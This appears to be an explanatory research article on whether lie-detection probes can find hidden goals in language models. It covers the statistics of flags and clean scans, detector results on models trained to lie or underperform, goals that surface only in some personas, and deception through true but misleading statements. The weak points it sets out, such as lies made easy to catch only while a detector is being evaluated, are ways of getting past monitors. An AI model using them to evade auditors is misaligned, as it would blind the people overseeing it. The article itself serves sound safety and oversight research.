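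The case for settling for the weak hope is that developers mainly need to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model may also have a bad goal without being aware of it, so auditors have to look for bad goals directly anyway. The case for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue a consistent plan across many conversations. A single harmful action could be a mistake that won't recur, but evidence that the model held a harmful goal would give auditors more reason to expect a repeat.

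The weak hope doesn't require high precision. If checking a flag takes one hour and an auditor would spend up to 100 hours to find one hidden proposition, any flag with a probability above 1% is worth checking. At 6.8%, the auditor finds one hidden proposition for every 15 hours of checking, assuming the check is reliable, compared with one for every 1,000 hours when picking candidates from the list at random. The average flag from Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe, at 2%, is also worth checking, but the flag for underperforming at maths, at 0.2%, is not.

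The strong hope requires a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. In the example, a candidate that began at 1 in 20 has odds of 3.9 to 1 after a flag. Those odds need to be multiplied by only about 5, which the independent second test would easily do. For a candidate that began at 1 in 1,000, the odds after a flag would have to be multiplied by about 260. A second test that catches 80% of hidden propositions would then need a false positive rate of 0.3% on innocent propositions the probe had flagged. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run the test on about 1,000 of those propositions without a single false positive. Finding that many would take about 100,000 innocent propositions, because the probe flags only 1% of them.

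The labels would also have to be more accurate than the ones researchers have now. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, although most of those examples concern facts that the conversation settles. If the errors are spread evenly, even a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of about 0.7% on such data, so nobody could use the data to confirm a rate of 0.3%.

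For hidden goals, mistakes about what the models believe could distort the likelihood ratio in either direction. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If some of their "lies" are honest, tests will understate the share of real lies a detector catches. But researchers can confirm a lie only when some method already reveals the belief behind it. Tests therefore tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect, which makes detectors look better than they are.

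Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors are far from meeting the strong hope but could plausibly meet the weak one. On the same kinds of model organism, Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reached a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. Their probe was trained on more varied data and read several layers at once, and in this comparison it could also use the model's written reasoning, where the hidden goal was explicit. Without that reasoning, a typical flag multiplies a proposition's odds by only about 20. That is enough to rank leads, but such a flag alone would raise a proposition to 95% probability only if it started at nearly even odds.

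## Does a scan that flags nothing clear the model?

If an auditor checks every flag from a scan and finds them all false, the model may still be hiding something. The scan would have ended the same way if the hidden fact was missing from the list, or if the detector didn't recognise the model's denial as a lie.

### What a clean result is worth

A scan is clean if checking confirms none of its flags. To see how much a clean scan should reassure an auditor, imagine 1,000 models, 100 of which each hide one fact. The auditor's list has 50% coverage, the detector has a true positive rate of 60%, and the auditor makes no mistakes when checking flags.

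The list contains the hidden fact for 50 of the 100 models, and the detector flags it for 30 of those. The other 70 models get a clean result, and so do the 900 that are hiding nothing. So 70 of the 970 clean results, or 7.2%, come from models that are hiding something. A clean result lowers the probability that a model is hiding something from 10% to only about 7%.

If s is the probability before the scan, c is the coverage and T is the true positive rate, then

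probability after a clean result = s × (1 − cT) / (1 − s × cT).

A clean scan multiplies the odds that the auditor's suspicion is correct by 1 − cT, which is 0.7 here. A flag from the detector in the earlier example multiplied a proposition's odds by 73, so a single flag can change an auditor's mind far more than a clean scan.

With 50% coverage, even a perfect detector would leave the probability at 5.3%. Lowering it from 10% to 1% would require coverage and a true positive rate of about 95% each. If the auditor wrongly dismissed a fifth of the correct flags during checking, a clean result would leave the probability at 7.8%.

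An auditor who wants more reassurance can add a second detector, a second list or both. The next table assumes that the second detector and list are as good as the originals and that their failures are independent.

| What came back clean | Probability that the model is hiding something |
|---|---|
| One list, one detector | 7.2% |
| One list, two detectors | 6.1% |
| Two lists, one detector | 5.8% |
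| Two lists, two detectors | 3.9% |

Real detectors and lists tend to miss the same things, so the actual gains would be smaller.

Clearing a model of one named goal is easier, because the auditor can make sure the goal is on the list. With a true positive rate of 60%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has that goal from 10% to 4.3%.

### How the threshold affects a clean result

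The true positive rate depends on the threshold. Suppose the scores of innocent propositions form a bell curve centred on 0, and those of hidden propositions form one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so no threshold separates the two groups. Raising the threshold removes false flags, but it also makes the scan miss more hidden propositions.

The next table shows this for a list with 5,000 innocent propositions. The last column again assumes 50% coverage, a starting probability of 10% and perfect checking.

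| Threshold | Expected false flags | True positive rate | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 528 | 89% | 5.8% |
| 2.25 | 61 | 60% | 7.2% |
| 3.25 | 2.9 | 23% | 9.0% |
| 4.25 | 0.05 | 4% | 9.8% |

The strictest threshold is about what the Bonferroni correction would require for a list this long. It almost guarantees no false flags, but it also makes a clean result nearly worthless. Lowering the threshold from 2.25 to 1.25 makes a clean result somewhat more reassuring but adds 467 false flags for the auditor to check.

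A scan that flags nothing can be a warning sign. At a threshold of 2.25, the auditor should expect about 61 false flags. If there are none, scores in the audit are probably lower than they were in calibration, in which case the detector would also miss most lies.

### Detectors on models trained to lie

A true positive rate of 60% is optimistic for lies that a model learned in training. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on 13 model organisms, which they made by training each of seven hidden behaviours into one or both of two Qwen models. For each one, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour and its denial, collected the base model's responses to that prompt, had another model edit them lightly, and trained the base model on the edited responses without the prompt.

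The table compares the detectors' median scores on these organisms with their scores on lies that the base models were prompted to tell. The "unrelated questions" detector prompts the model with 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie, then classifies the pattern of probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
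|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the false positive rate was 1%, these balanced accuracies imply a true positive rate of about 5% for the Apollo probe and 31% for the "did you lie?" probe. With 50% coverage, a clean result would then lower a 10% probability to 9.8% for the Apollo probe and 8.6% for the "did you lie?" probe.

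The detectors seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model, instead of training it, to conceal the user's gender, the "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably caused the probe's lower accuracy on the organisms that hide the same secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were already at about chance when the model was only prompted.

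A judge model did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read the whole conversation, including the reasoning that the organism wrote before answering. But Cooney and colleagues had discarded responses in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, so a reader of the reasoning was likely to catch the remaining lies. The judge also depends on having reasoning to read. Its balanced accuracy was 0.53 on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which answers without reasoning first.

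Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on the same kinds of organism, but their average true positive rate of 40% would still leave a probability of 8.2% after a clean result. They also tried a much simpler method that compares the probabilities the model gives to admitting and denying that it lied. Its median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908. Like Cooney and colleagues, they kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, so neither study measures how often a detector misses lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

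Wang and colleagues had less success with truth probes. They tried to reproduce the Apollo probe's results on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the AUROC on role-played lies was about 0.70, compared with 0.96 in the original work on Llama. Reading only the last token raised the best score to 0.82. The probes also did poorly on lies by the model from the auditing game, and the researchers then stopped working on the probes. They caution that such methods might do better with more development.

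Asking the models to classify their own statements worked better. This method's average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.88 when Wang and colleagues first trained the models on unrelated examples of honest confession. However, the models that had learned to lie had not learned to keep up a lie when someone quoted it back to them in a separate conversation. A model that lied in both conversations could defeat this method, and a clean result would then mean little.

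Auditors can also ask the same question several times. In most of Wang and colleagues' settings, including the auditing game, a model given a good honesty prompt was more likely to answer honestly at least once in four attempts than a model trained to be honest was in a single attempt. One denial is therefore weaker evidence than several. If the model confesses in any attempt, auditors still need to check the confession, because some models confess to traits they don't have.

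### New kinds of lie

Auditors don't know in advance what kind of lie they are looking for, so they need a detector that works on kinds absent from its training data. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors can do this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings where models contradict what they say under neutral conditions. In some of these settings, models flatter users, deny abilities they have, or give false explanations for their answers.

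The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect whether the assistant in a transcript had lied, training them on half the kinds of lie and keeping the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than prompting the original model. By the earlier calculation, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 catches only about 8% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. With 50% coverage, a clean result would therefore lower a probability of 10% only to 9.6%.

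The detectors seem to have learned something fairly superficial. Training on denials of an ability involving text characters helped them recognise deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve a claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 training examples, and combining more kinds of lie didn't make the detectors generalise better.

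*Liars' Bench* (2025), a benchmark that includes both prompted and trained lies, had already given similar results. Cooney and colleagues report that the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions method both had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of its settings.

Evidence from models whose lies no researcher planted is more encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked six models developed in China 90 politically sensitive questions, on which such models are known to make false statements. On every model except the smallest, all four types of probe separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The probes had been trained mainly on lies that contradict something in the conversation, so these lies were also of a new kind for them.

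The political test was easier than an audit in one respect, because it left out answers that were neither clearly false nor fully truthful. The lies were also about the world rather than the model's own goals. EleutherAI noted the same limitation in the lie-detection competition it entered, where many of the lies were factual claims that a judge could check without understanding the model's goals or intentions.

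The two studies differ in too many ways to say why one found good generalization and the other did not. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on activations, while Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a verdict. The probes were trained on about 153,000 conversations, compared with about 5,000 examples per detector. In tests of sabotage by AI agents, the probes were still improving with more data when the full training set was used.

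Large models may be able to identify some lies without a specially trained detector. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, given a simple prompt, could identify lies in their data with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves, possibly because a model playing a character tends to stay in the role.

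### Do the test models believe what they deny?

A detector might score low on a model organism because the organism doesn't believe the statement it denies. In that case, the denial is honest and the detector is right not to flag it.

Smith and colleagues argue that it is hard to rule out that a model giving wrong answers has learned a response without intending to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may only have learned to respond to the name, as an opossum plays dead without planning to fool anyone.

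Another problem is that a model prompted to lie may treat the prompt as fiction. In one benchmark, the model is told that it is a secret service agent guarding a secure facility, and the President asks it whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered by describing its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to make it say otherwise, and they think it may have really believed this.

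Researchers can try to instil the belief by training a model on documents that present it as true. But they then have to check whether the model believes it, which is the original problem. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they remove some of the behaviour that would have been evidence of it.

The survey by Cooney and colleagues found that the creators of three well-known families of model organisms, including AuditBench, had verified only that the models behaved as intended. The creators of one of them wrote that their models probably did not think of themselves as deliberately underperforming. Even a family with better evidence had weaknesses. An earlier model trained to believe that the user was female assumed the user was male in 23% of new tasks.

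Hopkins and colleagues had similar trouble with labels. About 25% of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information about how each had been produced. In some of their settings, a model chose a wrong answer because a star marked it, then gave a plausible explanation that left out the star. The model may have had no access to the real reason for its choice. If so, it concealed nothing, and training could not teach it to report the star.

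Published true positive rates may be too low, but they may also be too high, because tests tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. An auditor whose scan flags nothing therefore can't safely assume that the true positive rate is higher than the published figures.

Cooney and colleagues sketch how one could argue that a model has less than a 5% chance of believing that it has a particular dangerous goal. The argument starts from the measured share of lies that a detector misses. It must assume that the test models really were lying, that real training would not produce lies much harder to detect than theirs, and that models don't behave differently when someone is evaluating a detector. A capable model could make its lies easy to catch during such an evaluation and hide them better afterwards. Cooney and colleagues knew of no direct study of this in lie detection.

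### A clean result from the wrong conversation

A model may have a hidden goal in some conversations and not in others. The Bird Labs model, for example, has its goal only with business customers, and the probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained flagged just 2% of its denials to free users.

The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, and that this persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe may have been right in both cases. But an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would get a clean result for a model that misleads its business customers. With a true positive rate of 2% and 50% coverage, that result would leave a 9.9% probability that the model has a hidden goal.

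The organism that underperforms at maths may be a similar case. Cooney and colleagues found that organisms of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of maths questions unlike those in their training data, which is good evidence that they hadn't just memorised a response. Yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe rarely flagged the model's denials of this trait unless the model had just done a maths problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without a recent maths problem, the model may not represent itself as having the goal at all.

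Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probes can't support ambitious audits before a model's release until researchers understand personas better. In the meantime, auditors can repeat the scan under several system prompts and after tasks that might bring out the suspected behaviour. This produces more false flags, and the auditor has to guess the right circumstances as well as the right goal.

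### Concealment without a lie

A lie detector can work perfectly and still flag nothing if the model never says anything it believes to be false. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that a model which sincerely believes its harmful behaviour is good has no inner conflict for a deception probe to detect. A candidate proposition should therefore describe what the model does without judging it. For example, "steers customers to one supplier" is a better candidate than "acts against customers' interests", because a model that thinks the steering helps customers could honestly deny only the second.

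A model can also mislead people with true statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, disagrees with Smith and colleagues' suggestion that a detector for knowing falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception. Berger gives the example of Mr Bronston, a witness in an American court case. Asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, Bronston replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

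Berger tested truth probes on three small language models, using lies, honest answers and answers that were misleading but not false. Probes trained on bare statements flagged 79–84% of the lies, 47–57% of the misleading answers and 18–28% of the honest ones. Probes trained on short dialogues flagged 64–83% of the misleading answers and fewer of the honest ones. Some of the gap between lies and misleading answers may therefore come from the training data. But these tests used simple facts, and a model's evasions about its own goals could be harder to catch.

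In an answer scan, the auditor can make such evasions harder by requiring a "yes" or "no". If the model answers "Do you favour one country's interests?" by saying that it values balanced information, the detector can score only that statement, which may well be true. A plain "no" would be a claim about the goal itself. Requiring such answers still covers only the questions the auditor asks, and as Hopkins and colleagues point out, a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.
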